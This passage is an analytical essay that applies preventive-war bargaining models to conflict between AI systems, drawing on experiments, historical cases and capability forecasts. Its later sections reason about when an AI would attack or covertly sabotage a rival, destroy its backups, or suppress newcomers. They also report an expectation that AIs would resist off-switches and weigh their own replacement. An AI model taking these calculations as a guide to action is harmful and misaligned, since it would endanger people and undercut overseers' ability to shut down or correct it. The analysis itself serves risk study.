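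A side's decision to find out how strong it is can depend on the offer it expects. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, study this in a single round of bargaining over a prize worth 1. A receiver can spend resources to learn its own strength in secret, as states do through military exercises and weapons tests. A proposer then makes an offer without knowing whether the receiver has done so, and the receiver either accepts it or fights.

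Suppose the receiver would get between 0.3 and 0.5 from a war, depending on how much it would lose in the fighting, with every value equally likely. The proposer would get 0.4. If the proposer thinks the receiver hasn't investigated, it offers 0.4, the receiver's average value for war, and an uninformed receiver accepts. But this offer also makes investigating most worthwhile, because the receiver is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so any information could change its decision. Investigating is then worth 0.025 to the receiver. If the proposer knows that the receiver has investigated, it does better to offer 0.45, and the receiver still fights a quarter of the time.

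If private learning costs the receiver more than 0.025, the receiver stays ignorant and there is peace. If it costs less than about 0.006, the receiver always learns and the chance of war is 25 per cent. War is most likely at intermediate costs just under 0.025, where the chance is close to one-third. There the receiver learns only about two-thirds of the time, but the proposer doesn't know whether it has, and offers only a little over 0.4.

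Private knowledge can also prevent a war. If the receiver's strength is very uncertain and war would do little harm, the proposer may risk a low offer. A receiver that has discovered it is weak accepts the offer, whereas one that doesn't know its strength rejects it. Gibilisco and his co-authors find that greater uncertainty can even make peace more likely on balance, but only if the uncertainty is large and mostly about how much fighting would harm the receiver. Uncertainty about who would win makes war more likely throughout their model. This result fits a study they cite of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery (Tchaouchev 2025), which found that early doubts about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict and that demonstrations on the battlefield later reduced it.

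Their model has no growth in it, so it doesn't directly concern forecasts. But it suggests that an AI system's ability to predict its own progress could be dangerous even if the system never shared its predictions, because its rival would have to bargain without knowing them.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders thought Russia was weak but increasingly feared what it would become. *The Perception of Power* (Wohlforth, 1987) collects European officials' judgements of Russia at the time, and *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) reprints an extract about Germany.

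Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had been recommending war for years. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 he told his Austrian counterpart that such a good opportunity was unlikely to come again, and in 1912 he wrote that war was unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". By 1914 Russia had a growing economy and had adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the "Great Program". In May Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, German foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should bring about a war before then.

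German leaders disagreed about when the balance of power would change. In October 1913 the kaiser said that Russia need not worry him for six years, until about 1919. He had heard that the tsar, after a war council that March, had thanked God that Russia could not fight before then. Moltke thought Germany had only until 1916 or 1917. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later said that even with French help his country would have been weaker than Germany and Austria together until 1917 or perhaps 1918. By that reckoning Moltke's date was roughly right, if a little early.

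The size of the change is harder to judge. One widely used index of population, industry and armed forces puts Russia's share of world power at 18 per cent. Wohlforth thinks about 10 per cent fits opinion at the time better, though he admits any figure is somewhat arbitrary. Officials also thought power was most out of balance in 1905, when the index showed it in equilibrium.

Tessman, Peltier and Higgins argue in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior* that leaders cling to their first estimate of a rival and hardly revise it until a crisis forces them to. German officials stressed Russia's strength until Japan defeated it in 1905, then became uniformly dismissive. A model built on this idea matches the German documents better than the raw figures do. Tessman et al. conclude that Germany's strategy is best explained by its shrinking opportunity to act against Russia,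 not by its rivalry with Britain.

If the index is nearer the truth than the officials were, German leaders overestimated the coming shift because they underestimated Russia's strength at the time. In terms of the running example, a rival that really stood at 0.45 and was heading for 0.7 would shift the balance by 0.25, which just reaches the threshold. A side that put the rival at 0.3 today would expect a shift of 0.4 and attack, even if its forecast of 0.7 was correct. It would also overestimate its chance of winning.

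But the index may be the one that is wrong. Russia had far more people and soldiers than Japan and still lost to it in 1905. The First World War prevented any test of the forecast, since Russia's collapse in 1917 came after three years of fighting and is little evidence of how strong it would have been in peacetime. Those who feared Russia's growth seem to have been right that it was getting stronger and roughly right about when, but they may well have exaggerated how much. Their fear was not enough by itself to cause a war in 1909 or 1912, when Moltke was already urging one.

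## What people do when they know a shift is coming

Experimenters can study on a small scale how people respond to a coming shift in power by having them bargain for money in games whose rules include one. Unlike historians, who can't rerun 1914 with a better forecast of Russia's growth, they can change one rule at a time and see how closely people follow the reasoning in Fearon's and Powell's models.

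### The size of the shift and the cost of war

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a set of experiments with 470 students in Nanjing. The game has two stages, each with its own prize. In each stage, the rising player proposes a division of that stage's prize, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A war at either stage cancels any earlier division and decides who gets both prizes. Only the declining player can start a war, so it has no reason to fear an attack, and any war in the first stage is preventive rather than pre-emptive.

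Count each stage's prize as 1, and let $P$ be the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and $C$ its cost of fighting. An immediate war is worth $2P - C$. If the declining player waits, the most it can expect is the whole first prize, worth 1. Once it has accepted that, a war in the second stage would put its gains at risk on poor odds, so the rising player can safely offer it nothing more. The declining player should therefore attack at once if

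$$2P - C > 1.$$

In the baseline game, each prize was 10 tokens, fighting cost each player 5, and the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 to 30 per cent between the stages. An immediate war was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, one more than the rising player could offer. In the version with a smaller shift, that chance started at 70 per cent, so war was worth 9 tokens and a generous enough offer should have prevented it. Other versions changed the cost of war or gave the players some way to build trust.

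| Version of the game | Value of an immediate war to the declining player (tokens) | Prediction | Wars in the first stage | Wars after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | war | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| War costs 9 instead of 5 | 7 | peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| War costs 1 instead of 5 | 15 | war | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Binding promises | 11 | peace | 44.3% | – |
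| Two minutes of chat | 11 | war | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | war | 37.4% | 32.5% |

Changes in the power shift and the cost of war moved the war rate in the predicted direction, but never to 0 or 100 per cent. The players seem to have understood the game. In the baseline, rising players handed over the whole first prize 54 per cent of the time, then offered less than half a token on average in the second stage. Declining players ignored announcements of what the rising player planned to offer later, as they should have.

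Caution may explain much of the unexpected peace. A declining player who fought in the baseline had an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5. Many people would rather have a certain 10, which is also an even split of the total. The unexpected wars are harder to explain. With the smaller shift, a quarter of declining players turned down a certain 10 tokens for a gamble worth 9 on average. When war was expensive, they often rejected offers of 7, 8 or 9 tokens, although 7 should have been enough. Abbink and colleagues suggest that they were giving up tokens to teach rising players to offer more. This seems to have worked, because rising players learned to offer all 10 and wars nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

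The first four rows of the table are also relevant to forecasts. As the value of an immediate war rose from 7 to 9, 11 and 15 tokens, the war rate rose from 27 to 41, 57 and 72 per cent. Each extra token added about 7 percentage points up to a value of 11 and about half as much beyond that, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump at 10.

If people respond this gradually, a better forecast may hardly change how often they attack. Suppose a declining side thinks an attack is worth 9 on average, and a perfect forecast would reveal a value of either 7 or 11, with equal probability. If the side follows the theory exactly, the forecast raises the chance of war from 0 to 50 per cent. With the students' war rates, the chance rises only from 41.0 to 41.7 per cent. If the average is 11 and the forecast would reveal either 7 or 15, the chance falls from 100 to 50 per cent in theory, but only from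 57 to 49 per cent with the students' rates.

This extrapolation is rough because it combines results from different groups of students, all of whom knew the exact odds. People who knew they were uncertain might behave differently. Still, the extrapolation suggests that the large effects of accuracy in the models depend on agents switching sharply from peace to war at a threshold, which human players mostly didn't do.

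### Promises, talk and repeated dealings

In the Nanjing game, having a computer enforce the rising player's promises removed the commitment problem, but war still broke out 44 per cent of the time. A rising player had to promise at least 11 of the 20 tokens to match the value of war. Rising players promised less than that in 42 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of those offers led to war. Even when they promised enough, the declining player fought 32 per cent of the time.

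In theory, the rising player should gain most from being able to bind itself, because it can promise just enough to prevent war and keep everything saved by avoiding it. In practice, its average earnings barely changed (3.6 tokens, compared with 3.7 in the baseline), while the declining player's rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising side that expected to give away the whole benefit might see little reason to make its promises credible. This is a problem for proposals that depend on the stronger party opening itself to inspection.

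Conversation reduced war more than binding promises did, although nothing enforced what the players said. Two minutes of free chat before each round seem to have helped them agree on one of two simple deals, either all 10 tokens now and none later or 5 in each stage. The second deal is risky for the declining player, who has to trust the rising player to hand over the other 5 tokens later. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 per cent of the time in the baseline but 31 per cent after a chat.

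Playing with the same partner in all 20 rounds also helped players avoid war, but a war in one round made another in the next about 37 percentage points more likely. The benefit may not carry over to real shifts in power. The declining player regained its original strength at the start of each round and could then punish a partner who had treated it badly, which a side that declines permanently cannot do.

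### When the future is longer or richer

People usually cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. A coming shift in power can reverse this, because a longer future means more time in the weaker position for the side losing power. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) with 72 students who played Fearon's repeated game. The rising player's chance of winning a war went from 0.3 to 0.7 after the first period, and each side lost a fifth of one period's prize if they fought. After each period, a computer randomly determined whether the game would continue.

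For half the students, the chance of continuing after each period was 0.7, so a game lasted a little over three periods on average. For the other half it was 0.3, and most games ended after one period. This probability serves as the discount factor $\delta$ in Fearon's condition for war. The condition holds easily at 0.7, so the declining player should fight, but it fails at 0.3, where the declining player should accept an offer of about 0.73 of the first prize.

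The difference appeared only with practice. The first time they played, declining players in both groups rejected about 54 per cent of first-period offers. When they repeated the experiment, they rejected 63 per cent with the longer future and 51 per cent with the shorter one, though this gap could be due to chance. The gap was clearer when the rising player offered at least 0.7 of the prize, with rejection rates of 61 per cent for the longer future and 35 per cent for the shorter one.

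Tingley also ran the long version in an undergraduate course on game theory. Some students played before the lecture on repeated games and others played after it. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9 percentage points more likely to fight, but the margin of error ranged from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Together with the effect of practice, this is modest evidence that understanding such a game better makes people more willing to fight.

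A growing prize seems to have the opposite effect in *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 296 students in Jinan played in fixed pairs for 21 periods. Each period, the prize was split evenly unless a player challenged the split. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the prize, cost the challenger another 1 per cent of it, and divided the rest according to strength. The rising player's strength grew steadily from 0.2 to 0.8.

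A player who cared only about money would challenge whenever they were clearly stronger, which would produce conflict in 16 of the 21 periods, or 76 per cent, however the prize changed. The actual rate was 74 per cent when the prize shrank over time, 68 per cent when it stayed constant and 58 per cent when it grew. The difference between the shrinking and growing prizes is statistically significant, but the difference between the constant and growing prizes is not. The groups already differed in the first period, when the declining player challenged 83 per cent of the time if the prize was going to shrink and 56 per cent if it was going to grow.

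Jiang and colleagues explain this as an attempt to build goodwill. The declining player holds back while the prize is small, hoping that its partner will do the same later, when the prize is large and their positions have reversed. Pairs that began with a conflict fought in 78 per cent of the remaining periods, compared with 38 per cent for pairs that began peacefully. This is consistent with the goodwill explanation, but pairs with more aggressive players would also be more likely to fight both at the start and later.

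A challenge in this game wins a share of the current prize and has no effect on later ones, so it is not a preventive attack. If one war can secure the whole future, a growing prize should make war more likely. Suppose the Nanjing game had a first prize of 5 tokens and a second of 15. An immediate war would still be worth 11 to the declining player, but the rising player could offer only 5. If the prizes were 15 and then 5, the rising player could offer 11 and avoid war. Whether rapid economic growth would calm rivalry between AI systems therefore depends on whether an attack could permanently disable a rival.

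In a survey by Jiang and colleagues, 813 Americans put the chance of conflict between the United States and China within ten years at 32 per cent if the world economy grows and 45 per cent if it declines. Many people apparently share the intuition that growth brings peace, but their answers are not evidence that it does.

Dong and Huang (2026), two of the researchers behind the Nanjing experiments, registered a plan in March 2026 for a test with 360 participants, described in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*. In the test, closer economic ties enlarge the prize but help the rising side catch up. With moderate ties, the prizes are 13 and then 27 points, and war deducts 9. The declining player starts with a 60 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 40 × 0.6 − 9 = 15 points, more than the rising player can offer in the first stage. With close ties, the prizes are 20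 and then 30 points, and war deducts 15. War is again worth 15 points, but the rising player can now offer enough to prevent it.

In most versions, the declining player can also give up 2 points for a sanction that improves its later odds. The earlier games offered no way to slow a rival without going to war. The study's registry entry still listed no results in May 2026.

### Whether people would use new strength

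The preventive motive depends on what the rising side will do once it is strong. In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley asked Americans about both sides of a shift. In the first survey, 1,372 people read about an island that the United States shared with another country. The other country would become either slightly or much more powerful, and now wanted a small part of the American territory. Respondents were more willing to refuse and risk a conflict if they expected the larger shift.

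That difference disappeared when the story said that both countries would publicly agree to the new division. In theory the agreement should not have mattered, because nothing enforced it, and announcements did not matter in Nanjing. But a public treaty between countries may feel more binding than a plan typed to an anonymous partner, and respondents had nothing to lose if they misplaced their trust.

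When explaining their answers, respondents most often said that the United States should use its advantage while it still had one. Others thought mainly about how much a war would cost and how many people would die, or looked for an alternative to war, such as selling the island.

In the second survey, 1,388 people read a scenario in which the United States had already become stronger than its neighbour. Most did not want to take more of the island, even though they had read that many Americans were unhappy with the existing division. When Tingley left that detail out in a separate experiment, support for taking land disappeared.

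Students playing for money in Nanjing showed far less restraint in their second-stage offers than the survey respondents did. The respondents may be more moderate, or they may find it easy to be generous with an imaginary island. But if people fear another country's rise and regard their own as harmless, each side will misjudge how its growth looks to the other. Better forecasts of strength would not correct that mistake, because the mistake is about what a side will do with its strength.

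### Japan in 1941

A fast shift in power can also cut negotiations short, as it did before Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's reserves then shrank every month, while American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could not match. In September Japanese leaders agreed to prepare for war while the talks continued, and to decide on war if the talks offered no prospect of success by early October. They later extended the deadline to the end of November, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

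In Fearon's model, the rising side makes an offer and the other side answers at once. Real negotiators need time to discover what the other side will accept, and a declining side that has only months to act can't spend many of them talking. War may then break out even though an acceptable deal exists. A longer forecast could help by letting talks begin before the decline does, a benefit the models don't include. But it helps only if the declining side doesn't use the extra time to attack earlier.

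The United States could also have lifted its embargo, so Japan's position was closer to the endogenous shifts that Debs and Monteiro study than to an economic decline that nobody controls. The problem was that neither government would accept the other's terms, chiefly over Japan's war in China, before Japan's time ran out. AI systems might gain and lose strength within weeks, but they might also negotiate in seconds. Relative to the speed of the shift, they could have more time to bargain than Japan had, unless humans have to approve each step.

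### Expected shifts in the records of states

The statistical evidence on states is mixed. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, measured how often the preventive motive was present when wars broke out. It was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war, which suggests that it is also common among rivals that stay at peace.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* estimates the future power that leaders might have expected, and it does find an effect. The two results may differ because the studies measure the motive differently.

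*Commitment Problems*, an online statistics lesson, uses a simpler method that is closer to the question of accuracy. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were near each other or included at least one major power. For each year, it uses an index of national capabilities to measure how much their relative strength actually changed over the following year. In effect, it treats leaders as if they had a perfect one-year forecast. It then tests whether a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) was more likely to begin when a larger change was about to follow.

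There was an effect, but it was negligible in practice, according to the lesson. In half of the cases, relative strength changed by no more than about 5 per cent in a year, so the data contain few shifts large enough to matter in Powell's model. The data also don't show which side started a dispute, and a dispute can itself change the balance of power by leading states to arm or to destroy each other's forces.

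Such data also leave out shifts that states prevent by threat or agreement. We would therefore expect a weak link between shifts and wars whether leaders ignored shifts or foresaw them and handled them well.

### From students and states to AI systems

None of these experiments varied the accuracy of a forecast. They show how people behave when they know exactly what is coming, but comparing them with ordinary politics wouldn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because far too much else differs. Experimenters could test that effect fairly easily by making the shift uncertain, telling only some pairs beforehand whether it would happen, and comparing the war rates. If the arithmetic from the Nanjing results applies, the difference would be small for students.

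The size of the shift could matter more for AI systems that calculate more exactly than people do. In the Nanjing baseline, students fought 57 per cent of the time, while players who followed the theory would have fought every time. With the smaller shift, students fought 41 per cent of the time and players who followed the theory would never have fought. Exact calculation therefore leads to war more often in some situations and less often in others. The two games differed by only 2 tokens out of 20, so it also makes the outcome depend heavily on small differences. Two AI systems close to such a threshold would have reason to care about minor forecast revisions that people would probably ignore.

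Some of the habits that kept the peace among students might be missing between AI systems. The students liked even splits, disliked gambling with money they could have for certain, and trusted partners after a short conversation. Researchers can check whether language models play the same way, but a system's training could strengthen or remove any of these habits. The students' habits also led to war at times, because they fought to punish offers they thought unfair.

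The difference in stakes also makes comparison harder. A student who lost a war in the Nanjing experiment lost 5 tokens, worth 1 yuan, and started over in the next round. An AI system that lost might be shut down permanently. That could make it more cautious about attacking, but could also give it a stronger reason to avoid becoming too weak to defend itself.

States face stakes closer to those, but most power shifts in their history were gradual, and the governments involved could rarely disable each other in a single attack. That history therefore offers little direct evidence about rivals whose relative strength could double within a year.

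## How far AI systems fit the models

The models do not specify the size and speed of the power shift, the share of the prize that a war destroys, each side's patience, the overlap between the sides' goals, or the number of other parties. Nobody has measured these for AI systems able to fight each other, and some will depend on how people build and own the systems. Analysts can still work out which values would make a preventive attack worthwhile, and ask how well anyone could forecast the shift.

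Goldstein thinks war between AI and humanity is especially likely because the two sides would disagree about who would win, power would shift towards the AI side, and they would not recognise the same limits once fighting began. Each of these reasons applies differently when both sides are AI systems.

### When both sides are AI systems

Two AI systems would probably disagree less about the odds of winning a war than a human and an AI would. Goldstein expects people and AIs to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and expects people to be overconfident because many will never have thought of an AI as something to bargain with. Two AI systems trained on similar data should have less of either problem. But they would have no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and AI systems can behave oddly in unfamiliar situations, so they might agree and both be wrong. This would not cause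 a war through private information, but if both wrongly expected one side to decline, that could still cause a preventive war.

In a conflict between AI and humanity, AI is obviously the rising side. Two AI systems may both be growing fast, and power shifts between them only if one grows faster than the other. Whether AIs may improve themselves, one of the hardest disputes Goldstein considers, is therefore easier to settle between two AI systems. He sees no obvious compromise between people and AIs, because letting AIs improve even a little allows a small shift in power. Two AI systems could agree to improve at the same rate, which would leave the balance between them unchanged, provided each could check that the other was complying.

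Off-switches are less promising. Goldstein expects an AI to resist a switch that lets people turn it off, since accepting one would reduce its power. Two systems could each hold a switch for the other without either losing relative power. But this would create an enormous first-strike advantage unless each switch still worked after its holder had been turned off.

Goldstein's third worry is about keeping a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often based such expectations on obvious landmarks, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein fears that AIs and people would find few such landmarks, because an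 AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in return.

Two AI systems would have more to trade. For example, each could spare the other's backups or the copies working for customers. But no past conflict has established these as recognised limits, and a preventive attacker has a particular reason to destroy backups, because its rival could use them to recover. Successful limits would also make war less destructive, and in Powell's model this means a smaller shift in power is enough to provoke an attack.

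### The size and speed of shifts

AI capabilities are growing much faster than any country's economy. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

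Growth at this rate does not shift power if both sides grow equally fast. Suppose two systems start level and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. If one doubles its capability every four months and the other every five, the faster system's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after one year and 0.70 after two. It takes about two years and eight months to gain the 0.25 that provokes an attack in the running example. If the odds instead depend on the square of capability, so that small advantages count for more, the same gain takes sixteen months.

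A lagging system can also lose power without falling further behind in time. If one system is always six months ahead of another and capabilities double every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable and has a 0.74 chance of winning. If progress then becomes twice as fast for both, the same six-month lead makes the leader eight times as capable as the laggard, and its chance of winning rises to 0.89.

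That kind of acceleration may already have begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The table applies that range to the six-month lead.

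| Progress speeds up by a factor of | Leader's chance of winning | Power shift | Attack if war destroys 5% of the prize | Attack if war destroys 10% | Attack if war destroys 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.74 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.06 | yes, narrowly | no | no |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.22 | yes | yes | no |

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, METR's range for the speed-up includes some values that would lead to peace and others that would lead to war. To tell which outcome to expect, a laggard would need to know the speed-up more precisely than METR could estimate it after months of work with access to the company.

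Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. At that pace, even a short lead might decide a conflict.

Capability on research tasks differs from power. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that make decisive victory hard in wars between great powers, and that preventive conflict should therefore be unlikely if policymakers accept this view. These arguments are strongest for war over territory. If two AI systems fought mainly by breaking into each other's computers, a better method could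 be in use within hours, although control of chips, power stations and robots would still change hands slowly.

### What an attack would destroy, and whether it would last

The fraction of the prize that a war destroys, $d$, will vary between pairs of systems. It would be large if the attacker bombed data centres and small if it took them over through their own software.

The attacker also counts only its own losses. Goldstein notes that the computers AI systems run on may be in cities. An attack on them could kill many people and ruin companies that had no part in the dispute, but a system that cared about neither would leave those losses out of $d$ and go to war over a smaller shift in power than the total damage would justify. People could change this by making a system's owners pay for what it destroys, if the owners can control the system.

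The model also assumes that the loser of a war never recovers. In the running example, attacking is worth 0.56 per period and waiting is worth 0.44. Suppose a beaten rival has a chance $b$ of restoring itself from a backup and growing as strong as it would have without the war. The value of attacking falls to about $0.56 - 0.31b$, so waiting is better once $b$ exceeds 0.38. Good backups could therefore prevent a war without any threat of retaliation. They would be less likely to prevent it if the attacker had them too, because it would then have less to lose from defeat.

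Some attacks would be much smaller than a war. Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, observes that some ways of attacking AI targets need so little investment that there is little reason not to try them, even if they will probably fail. In the running example, stopping the rival's growth altogether would raise the declining side's payoff from 0.44 to 0.76, so a covert act of sabotage with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 0.016 per period. The declining side gains on average if the attempt uses up less than that and the rival can't tell who did it. The threshold of 0.25 then no longer applies, and even a small shift gives the declining side some reason to interfere.

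Cyberattacks might also make systems more cautious. Fearon suggests that when both sides may have broken into each other's computers, neither can be confident that a complex operation will go as planned. He calls this a mild force for peace, provided the two sides are about equally good at hacking. A system that could remove every intruder from its own machines and still disable its rival's would not have this doubt.

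### Systems that expect to be replaced

The declining side in the running example attacks only if its discount factor $\delta$ is above about 0.79. An AI system might have no built-in preference for the present, but its developers may replace it. If they do so with probability $r$ each period, and the system does not care what happens after that, then $\delta = 1 - r$. The system therefore won't attack if $r$ is above 0.21, which, if a period lasts a month, means it expects to be in service for less than about five months.

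A system might also care about its successor. If it values the successor's share $w$ times as much as its own, the discount factor becomes

$$\delta = 1 - r(1-w).$$

If a system has an even chance of being replaced each period and cares nothing for its successor, its discount factor is 0.5 and it waits. If it values its successor's share at 80 per cent of its own, its discount factor rises to 0.9 and it attacks. Loyalty to successors would help a system keep long-term promises, but here it also makes the system value the future enough to attack.

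A system's goals matter as much as how long it lasts. A system that aims for a particular state of the world will care whether that state holds after the system is gone, while one that aims only to finish its present task may ignore a decline in its power expected next year. Developers could in principle choose tasks and training that favour short-sighted systems, but such systems would also concede less when they are the rising side.

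### Copies with shared goals

The standard models assume that one side gains nothing when the other does well. This could be badly wrong for two systems built from the same model. Let $g$ be the value that the declining side places on its rival's share, relative to its own, so that $g = 0$ means their interests are opposed and $g = 1$ means that it does not care which of them gets the prize. For very patient sides, the condition for an attack becomes

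$$\Delta(1-d)(1-g) > d.$$

With a shift of 0.4 and a fifth of the prize at stake in a war, the declining side attacks only if $g$ is below 0.375. If the rising side cares about its rival to the same degree, it will also settle for less once it is strong. The right-hand side then becomes $d(1+g)$, and an overlap of 0.23 is enough to prevent the attack, even though the sides may disagree about most things.

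Identical copies do not always have the same goals. Two copies of one model may each aim to serve whoever runs it, which makes them opponents if their owners are rivals. Further training can also change a copy's goals. Goldstein recommends giving each AI system a strong national identity within a human state, to stop AI systems from uniting against people. The same measure could lower $g$ between systems that belong to different states, which would make war between them more likely. The benefit to human safety may justify that risk.

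### More than two systems

Armies lose strength as they move away from home, so countries on distant continents have some protection from each other. Goldstein finds no obvious equivalent for AI. If any system can reach any other through a network, every pair could fight, and the number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added. Five systems make ten pairs, and if each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of war in a given year, the chance of at least one war that year would be about 40 per cent.

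But a third system can also make an attack less attractive, because it may take advantage of the winner's losses. In the running example, attacking is no longer worthwhile if bystanders could take more than about a fifth of what the declining side would gain by fighting. This risk would restrain evenly matched systems more than one too strong for the others to threaten.

The first system to become powerful might be in that position. Suppose it would have a 0.95 chance of beating a newcomer now but only a 0.5 chance once the newcomer had caught up. The first system is then the declining side, and the shift in power is 0.45. It would gain by attacking unless a war would destroy more than 31 per cent of the prize, and a war against a weak newcomer might destroy very little. It could keep the benefits of its lead for a while and attack shortly before the newcomer became dangerous. If it could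 detect new projects early and everyone knew this, perhaps nobody would start one, and it could keep its position without a war.

The main obstacle to applying the models is that the first powerful system may not be free to act. Its developers may train the next system themselves and keep enough control to stop the first from interfering. The first system might also struggle to tell which of many small projects would become a serious rival. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that concentrating AI development in one organisation creates its own danger of a first strike and a single target that invites attack. The most dangerous period might therefore be just before one system became dominant, when others could still stop it.

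### What tempts states to attack

Burdette and Demelash examine the corresponding danger between states. They conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of their paper, reaches the same conclusions. These conclusions fit the case of the first powerful system, since a state that already has AGI may lose less by attacking a laggard than a laggard would by attacking it.

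Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the paper's four variables: the nature of the expected power shift, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes the excessive demands a rival might make once it was stronger.

The risk of preventive war between states is lower if AI spreads slowly through their economies and armies, because a state that is behind then expects to have time to catch up. Two AI systems have less of this protection, since a system may be able to use an improvement in itself immediately.

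How well an attack would work and how much the attacker would lose by it depend heavily on where the target system runs. Like Mazarr, the paper recommends dispersing and hardening data centres, and AI systems could take the same precautions. A state with a nuclear deterrent might protect a system that has none, and an attack on the system would then also be an attack on the state.

The last variable, how each side judges the other's intentions, is the least certain to carry over to AI systems. States infer each other's intentions from ideology, past wars and what their leaders say, but two new AI systems would have hardly any history with each other. They might learn more by examining each other's training, though this could confirm their fears as easily as remove them.

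Clark also points out that the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage, so telling them how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. He considers this a real dilemma for government advisers, but not a decisive reason to keep quiet. AI systems would face the same problem even without advisers, because they could work out for themselves how powerful AI may become.

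### Whether the forecasts are good enough

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra found after only a month that her January 2026 forecasts about software engineering were much too conservative.

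One-year forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, probably the most important skill in a conflict between AI systems. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

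Greater accuracy can raise or lower the chance of attack, depending on whether rivals already expect a large shift, but that result assumed that forecasts were right on average. If they are too low, as this pattern suggests, making them more accurate also raises the shift that a declining side expects, which gives it more reason to attack. This conclusion is tentative because Todd scored forecasts of progress in general, while a rival needs to predict the difference between its own progress and its opponent's. A side that underestimated both sides' progress equally might still be roughly right about which would be ahead. But if the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, faster progress for both widens its advantage, so even a shared error would lead the laggard to expect too small a shift.

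The timing of AI advances is also hard to predict. Todd found that a forecaster would have done quite well by assuming that advances company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. That range is useful for most purposes, but a declining side that must attack before a new system is ready would have to choose between striking up to a year early and risking being too late.

### Measuring strength today

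A side also has to know its rival's current strength, which is getting harder to measure. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers more than a year of progress. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limits. Estimates for two rivals tested on the same tasks would share some of this error, so their relative strength might be clearer than either score.

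METR's newer tasks are longer, and some depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Winning a conflict would draw on programming and mathematics, but also on choosing targets and guessing how an opponent will react.

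Developers keep some of the best evidence secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's assessment of the company, to avoid helping other AI developers. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant. A leading system's rivals might therefore know much less than the leader about its prospects, and even the leader would be unsure of them. Openness would improve the shared forecast, but it could also help the rivals catch up.

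### AI systems as forecasters
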